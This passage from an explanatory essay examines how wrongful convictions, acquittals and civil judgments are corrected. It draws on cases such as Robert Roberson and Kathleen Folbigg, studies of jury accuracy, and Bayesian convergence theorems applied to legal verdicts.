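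Critics first challenged the physics of the diagnosis. In 1987 a team in Philadelphia shook dolls fitted with sensors and found that the forces were far below those of an impact, and below the level thought to cause such injuries. Later studies found that short falls, infections and clotting disorders can produce some or all of the same findings, and that some children stay conscious for hours after a fatal head injury. In 2016 a Swedish government agency that assesses medical evidence found 30 relevant studies, none of high quality and only two of moderate quality. Many were circular because researchers had used the triad to classify children as shaken, which guaranteed that they would find the triad in shaken children.

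Paediatricians' organisations defend the diagnosis. The American Academy of Pediatrics has preferred the term "abusive head trauma" since 2009 because it also covers blows, but the academy still holds that shaking can injure or kill a baby. In 2018 it joined other medical societies in a statement that the diagnosis is not controversial among doctors who treat these children. According to the statement, doctors look for fractures and bruises as well as the triad, test for diseases and ask whether the carer's account fits the injuries. Defenders also point to carers who have admitted shaking a child with these injuries. Critics reply that some confessed only after police told them that doctors had already ruled out any other cause.

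Both sides agree that people do kill babies by injuring their heads, and that the triad alone does not prove it. What to do about an old conviction therefore depends on what the jury heard. If a doctor testified in the 1990s that only shaking could cause the triad, that doctor claimed more than the Academy now does. A conviction that also rested on broken ribs and a witness to earlier violence is much less doubtful.

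English judges took roughly this approach in 2005, when the Court of Appeal heard four cases together and held that the triad was a strong pointer to shaking but not proof. The court quashed two convictions, reduced a third from murder to manslaughter and upheld the fourth. The government also reviewed 88 other shaken baby convictions and found cause for concern in three. So an official search of old cases does not necessarily lead to mass releases, although a review that relies mostly on the original files can miss illnesses that nobody looked for.

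In November 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court voted six to one to bar prosecutors in two cases from presenting expert testimony that shaking alone, without an impact, had caused a baby's injuries. The state had shown that paediatricians accepted the theory, but not that specialists in biomechanics did, and the theory also depends on biomechanics. Neither defendant had gone to trial. The ruling protects people accused in future, but people convicted in New Jersey years ago must still bring a separate challenge.

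### Robert Roberson

Robert Roberson has tried to use the dispute to overturn his conviction in Texas. In 2002 he took his unconscious two-year-old daughter, Nikki, to hospital and said she had fallen out of bed. Doctors diagnosed shaking, and a jury sentenced him to death in 2003. His lawyers say she had undiagnosed pneumonia and had been given drugs that can suppress breathing. They also say staff mistook his flat manner, which came from autism, for guilt. The state replies that the case never depended on shaking alone, because there were signs that somebody had struck her.

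The Court of Criminal Appeals stopped Roberson's execution in 2016 so that a judge could consider the new science, but rejected his claim in 2023. One of his lawyers told The Texas Tribune (2024) that his was "the paradigmatic case" for article 11.073. In October 2024, the court granted a new trial under that law to Andrew Roark, whom a Dallas court had sentenced to 35 years for injuring a child. A doctor who had diagnosed shaking in Roark's case had also testified against Roberson. Roberson's execution was eight days away, and the court refused to stop it. He survived only because state legislators summoned him to testify about the law, and the Texas Supreme Court delayed the execution while it considered their request.

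In October 2025, a week before his next execution date, the Court of Criminal Appeals changed course and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether he was entitled to relief (Maule (2025), in *2025 in Review*). It told that court to take the Roark decision into account. In June 2026 his lawyers filed their arguments, but the state missed the deadline and asked for more time, according to KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*.

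On 4 December 2026 Roberson's lawyers told the trial court about Chandler Horak, another Texan accused after a shaken baby diagnosis. Prosecutors had dropped Horak's case in September after talking to a forensic expert and the state's medical examiner. Roberson's lawyers had already pointed to the case of Danyel Smith, who won a new trial in Georgia in July. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reports that they were still asking for a hearing date almost 14 months after his execution was stopped.

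### Kathleen Folbigg

In Australia, new science helped free Kathleen Folbigg by suggesting how her children might have died naturally. Her four young children died between 1989 and 1999. No medical evidence showed that she had smothered them, but prosecutors argued that four natural deaths in one family were highly improbable and that entries in her diaries amounted to confessions. In 2003 a jury in New South Wales convicted her of three murders and one manslaughter.

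The argument that two babies in one family are unlikely to both die naturally is much weaker if they could have inherited the same illness. Suppose that one baby in 2,000 dies suddenly from natural causes. If the deaths were independent, the chance that two given babies would both die is one in four million. Now suppose that their mother carries a genetic variant that each child has an even chance of inheriting and that kills a fifth of those who do. Each child then has a one in ten chance of dying from it, and the chance that both die is one in 100. Few mothers carry such a variant, but if a test finds one, two natural deaths are no longer so surprising.

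Geneticists found a variant of this kind in Folbigg and both her daughters. It affects calmodulin, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. A judicial inquiry heard early evidence about it in 2019 but concluded that she was guilty. In 2020, a Danish-led team published laboratory tests showing that the variant disrupted the protein about as badly as other variants known to cause sudden death. In 2021, 90 scientists and doctors signed a petition for her pardon.

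The state ordered a second inquiry under Tom Bathurst, its former chief justice, and the Australian Academy of Science helped choose the expert witnesses. Bathurst found a reasonable possibility that the variant had killed the two girls and that an underlying brain disorder had killed one of the boys. Because three of the deaths may have been natural, the pattern of deaths was weak evidence that Folbigg had killed the fourth child. Bathurst also accepted evidence from psychologists and psychiatrists that the diaries expressed a grieving mother's guilt and were not confessions. The governor pardoned Folbigg in June 2023, after 20 years in prison, and an appeal court acquitted her that December.

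Bathurst had to decide only whether there was reasonable doubt about Kathleen Folbigg's guilt, not how the children died. That is a much easier test to meet than Virginia's "no rational trier of fact" standard. Even so, she needed two inquiries and a group of scientists willing to take up her case.

### How discredited methods survive in court

When prosecutors offer expert evidence at a new trial, the judge decides whether it is reliable enough for a jury. Judges often look at what other courts have done, so a method can remain admissible after scientists have rejected it. The best-known example is bite-mark comparison, in which a dentist matches marks on skin to a suspect's teeth. In 1975 a California appeal court allowed it in *People v. Marx*, although the judges acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bites. The marks were unusually deep and clear,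 but courts elsewhere cited the decision when they admitted comparisons of much fainter marks, and later courts cited those rulings. A long list of precedents can therefore look like broad support for a method that no court has properly tested.

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported that bite-mark analysis and other comparison methods lacked standards, according to WHYY's *Hairy evidence*. A Pennsylvania judge still ruled in 2017 that prosecutors could use bite-mark evidence at the retrial of Paul Aaron Ross for murder. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found no good evidence that everyone's teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately or that dentists can interpret it reliably. In 2015 the Innocence Project said that some places still used hair comparison where DNA testing was too slow or expensive, and the Justice Department's current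 rules still let analysts testify about hair comparison within limits.

Since December 2023, an amended federal rule has more firmly required judges to check that an expert's opinion follows from reliable methods. The rule does not reopen old cases, and it applies to federal trials, while most violent crimes are prosecuted in state courts.

Some people convicted on bite-mark evidence have later won in court. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals declared Steven Chaney innocent in 2018, after a dentist withdrew his testimony that the odds were "one to a million" that someone else had made the mark. In Louisiana, the dentist Michael West had linked Jimmie Duncan's teeth to marks on a dead child. Maule reports that a judge found Duncan factually innocent in 2025, and that he left death row on bail that November, after 27 years.

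Charles McCrory lost in Alabama with similar evidence. A jury had convicted him in 1985 of killing his wife, after a dentist matched his teeth to marks on her arm. The dentist withdrew that opinion in 2019. Before the hearing on his claim, prosecutors offered to release McCrory if he pleaded guilty, but he refused. The Alabama courts then denied him a new trial, partly because the jurors had seen the photographs and the model of his teeth and could have compared them for themselves. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed because the constitutional question needed more study in the lower courts, but she urged state legislatures to pass changed-science laws in the meantime.

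## Are wrong acquittals and wrong civil judgments corrected?

Changed-science laws, DNA testing laws and review commissions all serve convicted people. Other rules apply when a court acquits a guilty person or orders the wrong party to pay damages, and those rules leave less room for correction.

### Proof of guilt after an acquittal

In December 1991 a Kentucky jury acquitted Mel Ignatow of murdering his girlfriend, Brenda Schaefer. The next year a man laying carpet in Ignatow's former house found rolls of film hidden in a floor vent. The film contained photographs of the crime, and Ignatow then admitted in court that he had killed her. Kentucky could not try him for murder again, so he went to prison only for lying under oath.

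The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a second trial for the same offence, with no exception for new evidence. An acquittal stands even if the judge got the law badly wrong. In *Fong Foo v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an acquittal while accepting that it might rest on "an egregiously erroneous foundation". *The Double Jeopardy Clause, Newly Discovered Evidence, and an Unofficial Exception* explains that changing this rule would require a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

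There are a few ways around the rule against double jeopardy. The federal government and each state count as separate sovereigns, so one can prosecute after the other has failed. This allowed a military court to convict Timothy Hennis after his acquittal in North Carolina. Illinois retried Harry Aleman for murder in the 1990s because he had bribed the judge who acquitted him and so had never been at risk of conviction. Victims' families can also sue, as they did in O. J. Simpson's case, but they can win only money.

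American police and prosecutors have little reason to re-examine an acquittal because a second prosecution is rarely possible. Nobody keeps a list of wrongful acquittals comparable to the National Registry of Exonerations.

### England's exception

English law had a similar rule for more than 800 years, according to *What is Double Jeopardy?* (Derry, 2019). William Dunlop was acquitted of the 1989 killing of Julie Hogg, then confessed to a prison officer ten years after her death. Prosecutors could charge him only with perjury. Hogg's mother campaigned to change the law. So did supporters of the family of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager murdered in London in 1993, after a private prosecution of three suspects failed.

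In 2001 the Law Commission recommended a murder-only exception to the double jeopardy rule, according to its *Double Jeopardy Report summary* (2015). Parliament went further in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which also covers rape and other very serious offences and applies to acquittals from before the Act.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Retrial of Serious Offences* describes how an acquitted person can be retried. Police normally need written consent from the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, before they can arrest, question or search that person. The Director must also personally approve an application to the Court of Appeal. The judges quash the acquittal if the new evidence is compelling and a retrial is in the interests of justice, and a new jury then hears the whole case. Prosecutors can apply only once for each offence, even if they find more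 evidence later.

Dennis McGrory's case shows how long a correction can take. In 1975 somebody raped and murdered 15-year-old Jacqueline Montgomery at her home in north London. Police arrested McGrory, who was injured and had a page from her diary in his pocket, but the court acquitted him. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How new evidence overturned a 1975 murder acquittal* reports that newer DNA methods proved he had sexual contact with her just before she died. A second jury convicted him, and in January 2023 a judge sentenced him to life imprisonment.

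Not all of these cases depend on science. In 2017 a jury accepted that Robert Rhodes had killed his wife, Dawn, in self-defence. A child who was there later told police that Rhodes had planned the killing and had told the child to injure Rhodes's back. A second jury convicted him of murder. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecuting a complex and unique double jeopardy case* calls the case unusual because most of the service's double jeopardy retrials involve forensic evidence.

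Retrials under the Act have led to at least nine convictions since Dunlop pleaded guilty to murder in 2006. The New South Wales Bar Association's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2019) lists 17 English court decisions on the Act, some of them refusals. As an illustration, if English juries acquitted 1,000 people a year of the offences on the Act's list and a tenth of them were guilty, there would be about 2,000 wrongful acquittals in 20 years, and nine convictions would correct fewer than one in 200.

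Scotland passed its own law in 2011, with a stricter test for new evidence than England's. English prosecutors can rely on evidence that nobody presented at the first trial, although the judges will consider whether the police or prosecutors were careless. In Scotland, the evidence must have been impossible to obtain with due diligence, and the judges must think it highly likely that a reasonable jury would have convicted. The New South Wales Bar Association found three applications in the Scottish law's first eight years or so, all for murder, and the judges allowed two of them.

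In its 2025 *Criminal appeals* consultation, the Law Commission asked whether England should allow retrials after acquittal for more sexual offences and for some historic offences that the Act does not cover.

### How often do juries acquit the guilty?

Researchers have no equivalent of the Virginia files for acquittals, so they must estimate the error rate indirectly. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) used 290 criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In each trial, the judge had recorded the verdict he or she would have given. The judge and jury agreed in 77 per cent of cases. They would have agreed in 62 per cent by chance, because both usually favoured conviction.

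When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement contains information about accuracy even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose that the judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

The solution is p = 0.87, which would mean that juries gave the wrong verdict in about one case in eight. (The equation also has a solution of 0.13, but that would mean that juries were nearly always wrong.)

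Spencer argues that the 87 per cent estimate of jury accuracy is probably too high. The method assumes that judges are no more accurate than juries, but they may be slightly more accurate because they have more experience and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not. It also assumes that judges and juries err independently, but a convincing, mistaken eyewitness can fool both, and the method cannot detect an error on which they agree. If shared mistakes raised the agreement rate by 11.5 percentage points, the estimate would fall to 78 per cent.

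Spencer estimated wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions separately by fitting a statistical model that also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. The model treats each defendant's true status as unknown and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings. The table gives one version of the results as approximate numbers of defendants.

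| True status, as estimated | Jury convicted | Jury acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 180 | 29 |
| Not guilty | 20 | 61 |

On these figures, juries convicted a quarter of the people who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of those who were guilty. But most defendants were guilty, so wrongful acquittals outnumbered wrongful convictions. About 32 per cent of the acquittals were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the convictions.

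These percentages are much less certain than the 87 per cent. The standard error on the 32 per cent is nine points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 15 to 50 per cent even if the model is right. The trials were not a random sample, and the researchers who collected them chose two of the four places because juries there often failed to reach a verdict. The rate at which judges and juries agree does seem stable over time. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found essentially the same rate as a famous study of trials in the 1950s.

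The meaning of "guilty" in the model is also unclear. If the evidence against a guilty man is weak, the judge and jury may both favour acquittal, and the model will probably class him as not guilty. His acquittal is a factual error even though the jury has followed the law, so the share of acquittals that free a guilty person could be higher than a third.

### Civil verdicts on appeal

Either side can appeal in a civil case, so courts can correct errors that favoured either the plaintiff or the defendant. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, studied 8,038 trials in 46 large American counties and the 549 appeals that reached a decision. Judges reversed 41.5 per cent of the judgments that defendants appealed, but 21.5 per cent of those that plaintiffs appealed.

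The Texas Lawbook reports a similar gap in a study of one year of Texas appeal court decisions. The courts reversed 49 per cent of plaintiffs' wins and 25 per cent of defendants' wins. For jury verdicts alone, they were four to six times more likely to overturn a win for the plaintiff than one for the defendant.

One possible reason is that appeal judges think juries are too generous to plaintiffs, and so examine verdicts in their favor more closely. Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, tested this explanation against the possibility that the two sides appeal different kinds of case. A defendant facing a large award may settle after the trial unless the grounds for appeal are good, while a plaintiff who has won nothing has less to bargain with. Plaintiffs and defendants appeal at similar rates, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Trials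 on Appeal Part 1*, but their appeals may not be equally strong.

The burden of proof could also make defendants more likely than plaintiffs to win on appeal. A plaintiff must prove every part of the claim, so a defendant can win an appeal by defeating any one part or by challenging the size of the award. A verdict for the defendant may mean only that the jury was not persuaded, and judges working from a transcript can seldom say that it should have been.

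We therefore can't tell from the reversal rates which side benefits more from mistakes at trial. The rates also cover only the roughly one trial in 15 that led to a decided appeal, so judges overturned about 2 per cent of all trial outcomes, often for legal errors unrelated to the facts.

### Malpractice claims and the medical evidence

To find out how often civil outcomes are factually wrong, researchers need an independent check on what happened, and medical malpractice is one of the few areas where they have one. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert and colleagues (2006) asked specialist doctors to review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors decided whether treatment had injured the patient and, if so, whether a medical error was to blame. The table leaves out a few claims they could not classify.

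| Reviewers' finding | Claims | Compensated |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 653 (73%) |
| Injury but no error | 515 | 145 (28%) |
| No injury | 37 | 6 (16%) |

The outcome matched the reviewers' opinion in 73 per cent of claims. Among the mismatches, 236 patients with a valid claim got nothing, while 151 without one were paid. A payment was about 2.7 times as likely when there had been an error as when there hadn't, so a payment is some, but not strong, evidence of an error. Payments for claims without an error averaged about $313,000, compared with $522,000 for claims with one.

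Most of these claims were settled, and only about 15 per cent went to a verdict, so the study mainly measures how lawyers and insurers value claims. The reviewers could also be wrong. They agreed with one another only moderately well about errors, and some files revealed how the claim had ended, which may have influenced them.

*Doctors & Juries* (2007), by the law professor Philip Peters, reviewed research on malpractice trials. Doctors won 80 to 90 per cent of the cases in which medical reviewers thought the evidence of negligence was weak, and about half of those in which the reviewers thought it was strong. Juries in malpractice trials therefore seem to err more often in the doctor's favour. If the same is true of other civil trials, appeal judges are mostly overturning verdicts for plaintiffs, where there are fewer mistakes to correct. To settle this, studies would have to check individual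 appeals against the facts.

Many injured patients never reach an insurer or a court. Another study by Studdert and others found that 97 per cent of patients injured by negligence in Utah and Colorado in 1992 did not sue.

### One year to find new evidence

Once the appeals in a federal civil case are over, the main way to reopen the judgment is Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It lets a judge set aside a judgment because of new evidence that the losing party could not have found within the 28 days allowed for requesting a new trial. The party must file within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment. An appeal usually does not pause the one-year limit.

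The same one-year limit applies to judgments won through an opponent's fraud or affected by a mistake or excusable neglect. The rule's last clause covers "any other reason that justifies relief" and has no fixed deadline. But the Supreme Court allows it only in extraordinary circumstances, and a party cannot use it to bring in new evidence after the year is up.

Courts can throw out a judgment much later if somebody corrupted the proceedings. In 1932 a glass company, Hartford-Empire, won a patent case with the help of a trade journal article praising its invention. Its lawyers had helped to write the article and had arranged for a union leader to sign it. Its opponent, Hazel-Atlas, paid $1 million. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 1944. The losing party has no such remedy when an honest expert turns out to be wrong.

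Rule 60(b) is more flexible about orders that control future conduct. A judge can lift an injunction when it would no longer be fair to enforce it, so a factory ordered to stop using a chemical could return to court if the chemical proved harmless. If the factory had paid damages instead, it generally could not get the money back.

### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone gel breast implants in the 1960s, before the law required manufacturers to show such devices were safe. By the 1980s some women with implants had developed autoimmune diseases. In December 1991 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer. Hopkins had a connective tissue disease, and her experts said silicone from ruptured implants had caused it. A few months later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted silicone implants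 mainly to women in clinical studies, because manufacturers had not proved them safe.

Thousands of women sued. Doctors had reported individual cases, but no large study had compared women with and without implants, so jurors had to choose between experts who disagreed. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of $4.25 billion. More than 400,000 women registered, far too many for the fund to pay, and the agreement collapsed after Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

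The first large comparison appeared in June 1994. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had followed 749 women with breast implants and 1,498 without, and found connective tissue disease about equally often in both groups. The study was too small to rule out a rise in such rare diseases, but larger ones also found little or no increase. In 1998 a panel of scientists appointed by a federal judge reached the same conclusion. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, then reviewed all the research. Its report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), found no convincing evidence that implants caused systemic disease, but did find that ruptures, infections and painful hardening of the surrounding tissue were common.

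Because of these findings, judges increasingly refused to let experts testify that silicone caused systemic disease, and new claims of that kind largely stopped. But the findings did not help defendants who had already lost. Dow Corning had one year to offer new evidence against Hopkins's award, and that year ended in about early 1993, before the Mayo study came out. An appeal court upheld the award in 1994, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1995. No court is known to have made a woman return such an award after the 1999 report.

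In November 1999, five months after the report, a bankruptcy judge still approved a Dow Corning plan that set aside billions of dollars for women with implants. Payments began in 2004, and women could claim for disease until 2019. They had to document their illness but not prove that implants had caused it.

Not all of this money was paid because of factual error. A settlement is a payment to end a lawsuit, not a finding of fact, and Dow Corning's plan also paid for ruptures, which were real injuries. Most of Hopkins's award was punitive damages, based on evidence that the company had hidden what it knew about leaks. The jury could have been right about that conduct even if it was wrong about the cause of her disease.

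The scientific view has also changed since 1999. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on the general market in 2006. It has since concluded that implants, mainly those with a textured surface, can cause a rare cancer of the immune system, and in 2019 one manufacturer recalled its textured models at the agency's request. Since 2021, implants have carried the FDA's most serious warning, and surgeons must go through a checklist of risks with each patient.

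The warning also mentions fatigue, joint pain and other symptoms throughout the body that some women report, though doctors have not established that implants cause them. A 2018 Israeli study of about 25,000 women with implants found that their odds of an autoimmune or rheumatic disease were 22 per cent higher than those of similar women without implants. An increase that small could be due to other differences between the two groups. If better research confirmed a link, women who lost their cases in the late 1990s would be as far outside the one-year limit as Dow Corning was.

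## Do verdicts converge on the truth as tested beliefs do?

Scientists kept studying silicone implants for decades after the award to Mariann Hopkins became final, and they changed their conclusions more than once, but the award stayed the same. Beliefs that people keep testing tend to approach the truth, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which they must. We can check whether verdicts meet the same conditions.

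Convergence can mean that the official finding in a single case moves closer to what happened, or that F(t), the share of a year's wrongful convictions that officials have found after t years, keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

### What the theorems require

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light, which some researchers calculated from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others measured with laboratory equipment. Their results differed at first but moved towards the same figure as they improved their methods.

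Peirce accepted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and could even make everyone believe something false for as long as the human race lasted. He also considered historical facts that seem lost for ever, but thought it "unphilosophical" to assume that any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated it for long enough. He pointed out that astronomers had recently learned what distant stars are made of. This is a reason not to give up on an old case, but it concerns what unlimited investigation would find, and prisoners' cases get very little. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, notes that Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry.

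In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem about how beliefs approach the truth. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, sets out the proof. Suppose that somebody gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then updates those probabilities on a long series of independent observations. If there are only two hypotheses, such as guilt and innocence, the theorem says:

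P(true hypothesis | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Here x₁ to xₙ are the observations. As they accumulate, the probability that the person gives to the true hypothesis approaches 100 per cent.

Beliefs don't converge on the truth if the person ruled it out at the start. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the example of someone who is certain that an unknown number is zero. If the number isn't zero, no amount of data will change that person's mind. Suppose a prosecutor puts the odds of a prisoner's innocence at 1 to 999, then sees evidence that is a million times more probable if the prisoner is innocent than if the prisoner is guilty. The odds should become about 1,000 to 1 in favour of innocence. A prosecutor who started at zero would stay there, because a million times zero is zero. Miller replies to critics of the theorem that this is a fault in the starting beliefs,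 and that well-chosen ones rule out very little.

Informative evidence also has to keep arriving. Evidence is informative only if the hypotheses predict different results. More DNA tests would not settle a dispute about consent, because both accounts predict the same result.

Finally, the person testing a belief has to use the evidence, which courts are sometimes not allowed to do. In *Shinn v. Martinez Ramirez*, the Supreme Court barred federal judges from relying on testimony that one of them had spent seven days hearing.

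In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about disagreement. It concerns two people who start with different beliefs but see the same stream of data. If neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible, they will eventually give almost the same probabilities to whatever might happen next. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts by expecting 11 per cent heads and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their expectations are only about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a different theorem guarantees this result for a coin with a fixed bias.)

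Prosecutors, judges and prisoners often do not see the same evidence. If officials hide evidence that favours the defence, a judge who reasons perfectly from the rest could stay convinced indefinitely that the prisoner is guilty.

Doob's theorem and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem describe an infinitely long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives another theorem that estimates how quickly evidence will refute a false hypothesis, and it does not need observations of the same kind. Suppose that a prisoner is innocent, and that each new line of inquiry has a 10 per cent chance of producing a result that would be impossible if he were guilty. The chance that 19 independent inquiries will produce at least one such result is:

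1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 0.86

Few prisoners get anything like 19 independent inquiries.

### Ten tests and ten reviews

Independent results multiply. Suppose that the odds of a prisoner's innocence are 1 to 99, and that a test gives a result four times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds rise to 4 to 99, which is still only a 4 per cent chance of innocence. If ten independent tests each give a result of that strength, their combined likelihood ratio is:

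4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

The odds are then more than 10,000 to 1 that he is innocent.

Now suppose there was only one test, and ten courts in turn review its record. The likelihood ratio is still 4, and the chance of innocence still 4 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating results that depend on one another as a single observation, and ten readings of one transcript are an extreme example. Peirce wrote elsewhere that no correct argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence.

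New evidence is not always independent. Several witnesses may pick the same innocent man because police showed them all the same misleading photograph. The evidence against hundreds of British subpostmasters came from one computer system.

Extra reviewers still help somewhat, because anyone can misread a record. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and are right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups are infallible. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains that the idea fails in court because jurors all see the same evidence. As a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right therefore approaches only the chance that the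 evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the record points the wrong way in one case in ten, and each reader correctly judges which way it points 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the readers would reach the truth.

| Readers | Record sound | Record misleading | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Majority of nine | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| Majority of a very large number | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |

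Adding readers helps only when the record is sound. When the record is misleading, a single reader sometimes reaches the right answer by mistake, but a majority of nine rarely does. Further review by majority vote therefore makes this kind of error harder to correct.

A prisoner may need only one court to reverse the conviction, not most of them. But a court that frees an innocent person by misreading a misleading record will misread sound records just as often, and so free guilty people at the same rate. That would fit the similar reversal rates in Garrett's study, though that comparison is weak.

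Scientific discoveries can change how strongly an old trial record supports the verdict. The deaths of Kathleen Folbigg's children became much weaker evidence of murder after geneticists found the calmodulin variant, which judges could not have discovered by rereading the trial transcript.

### How a verdict differs from a tested belief

Nobody can check a robbery conviction by repeating the robbery, as a physicist can check a measurement of the speed of light by repeating it. The police also usually stop investigating after a conviction, so new evidence tends to emerge only if the prisoner's side looks for it or someone finds it by chance.

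The speed of light will also be the same in a hundred years, but the traces of a crime disappear. How fast they do so determines whether F can reach 100 per cent. Suppose that a hidden error has a 2 per cent chance of discovery in the first year, and that this chance falls by a tenth each year. The yearly chances add up to:

0.02 + 0.018 + 0.0162 + … = 0.2

F then levels off at about 18 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent only if the yearly chances add up to infinity, as they would if the chance stayed at 2 per cent for ever. Better methods can offset some of the loss, as they did in Peter Sullivan's case.

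A trial also has to end with a decision. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court's leading case on scientific testimony, Justice Harry Blackmun explained that the rules of evidence exist to resolve legal disputes, not to seek "cosmic understanding". If jurors judged probabilities perfectly and convicted whenever they were at least 95 per cent sure, one in 20 of the defendants who only just met that standard would be innocent. A researcher who is 95 per cent sure of something can keep testing it. Peirce described belief as both a stopping place and a new starting place for thought, but a court has usually finished with the facts once it reaches a verdict. There are good reasons for this, as Bator argued, but those innocent defendants stay convicted unless somebody reopens their cases.

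People who act on a false belief about the physical world often find out quickly. If engineers overestimate the strength of a beam, it may break when they load it. A judge or juror who helps to convict an innocent person usually doesn't find out, because a wrongful conviction looks like a correct one. The prisoner suffers for the mistake, and so do later victims if the culprit is still free. American judges and prosecutors are generally immune from damages claims over what they do in court. A prosecutor who overlooks an old error will probably face no consequences, but one who finds it may have to admit it to a victim's family and to colleagues.

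Researchers who can show that a published measurement is wrong can publish a better one, but only a few officials can undo a conviction, and the law limits when they may act. In the United States, generally nobody can undo a wrongful acquittal.

Beliefs can also change gradually. A result with a likelihood ratio of 4 against a hypothesis should make a researcher somewhat less sure of it, and a second such result should make her less sure still. A conviction stands unchanged until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. A prisoner who files as soon as he has one modest piece of evidence may lose and use up his only ordinary federal challenge. If he waits to collect more, he may miss the deadline.

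### A chain of chances

Physical evidence can overturn a conviction only if several conditions are met. The table applies these conditions in turn to 1,000 wrongful convictions. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Share that passes | Convictions left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful convictions | – | 1,000 |
| The crime left a decisive trace | 10% | 100 |
| Somebody kept it | 50% | 50 |
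| Somebody tests it | 30% | 15 |
| A court acts on the result | 70% | 10.5 |

Courts would correct about ten of the 1,000, or 1 per cent. The figure is this low because the shares of cases that pass each step are multiplied together, even though no step after the first is especially unlikely.

If lawyers tested 60 per cent of the surviving traces instead of 30 per cent, courts would correct 21 convictions, twice as many. Keeping every trace would have the same effect. If courts acted on every result but nothing else changed, the total would rise only to 15. Even if every trace were kept and tested, and courts acted on every result, 900 of the 1,000 innocent people would still need some other kind of evidence, such as a hidden police file or a witness who admits to lying.

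Time affects the result only by changing one of the shares, for instance when a better test turns a useless stain into decisive evidence or a court clerk throws the stain away. This fits the drop in exonerations after prisoners leave death row, when they have as much time as before but less help.

The model is too simple in several ways. Doubling the number of tests doubles the corrections only if the new cases are as promising as the old ones, and lawyers presumably start with the most promising cases. Lawyers also don't know in advance which clients are innocent. If six in ten tests confirm guilt, they would need nearly 40 tests to find the 15 innocent people in the table.

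The 70 per cent share for the last step may also be too high. In Virginia, by a rough calculation, officials had cleared only one in six of the people whose DNA results supported a claim of innocence. At that rate, the 15 tests in the table would lead to only two or three exonerations.

### Can courts learn from geology?

Some sciences reach well-supported conclusions about events that nobody can repeat. Geologists, for example, have strong evidence that a meteorite caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, argues that sciences of the past are not inferior to experimental ones, because past events usually leave far more traces than scientists need to identify them. A volcanic eruption produces ash, pumice, gas and basalt, and a small fraction of this material is enough to show that it happened.

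The philosopher Carol Cleland uses the example of a perfect crime. The criminal would have to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but a detective might need only one of them. If Cleland is right, many old convictions could still be checked, including some in which the original investigators found very little.

According to Cleland, historical scientists compare several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains better than the others. Geologists studying the extinction of the dinosaurs found a layer rich in iridium, which is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteors, and then more shocked quartz than any known volcanic process could have produced. The DNA match to William Hendricks played a similar part in the Bintz brothers' case. Criminal trials are less suited to this method because the jury mainly considers one explanation,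 that the defendant did it, and police may have stopped looking for other suspects before the trial.

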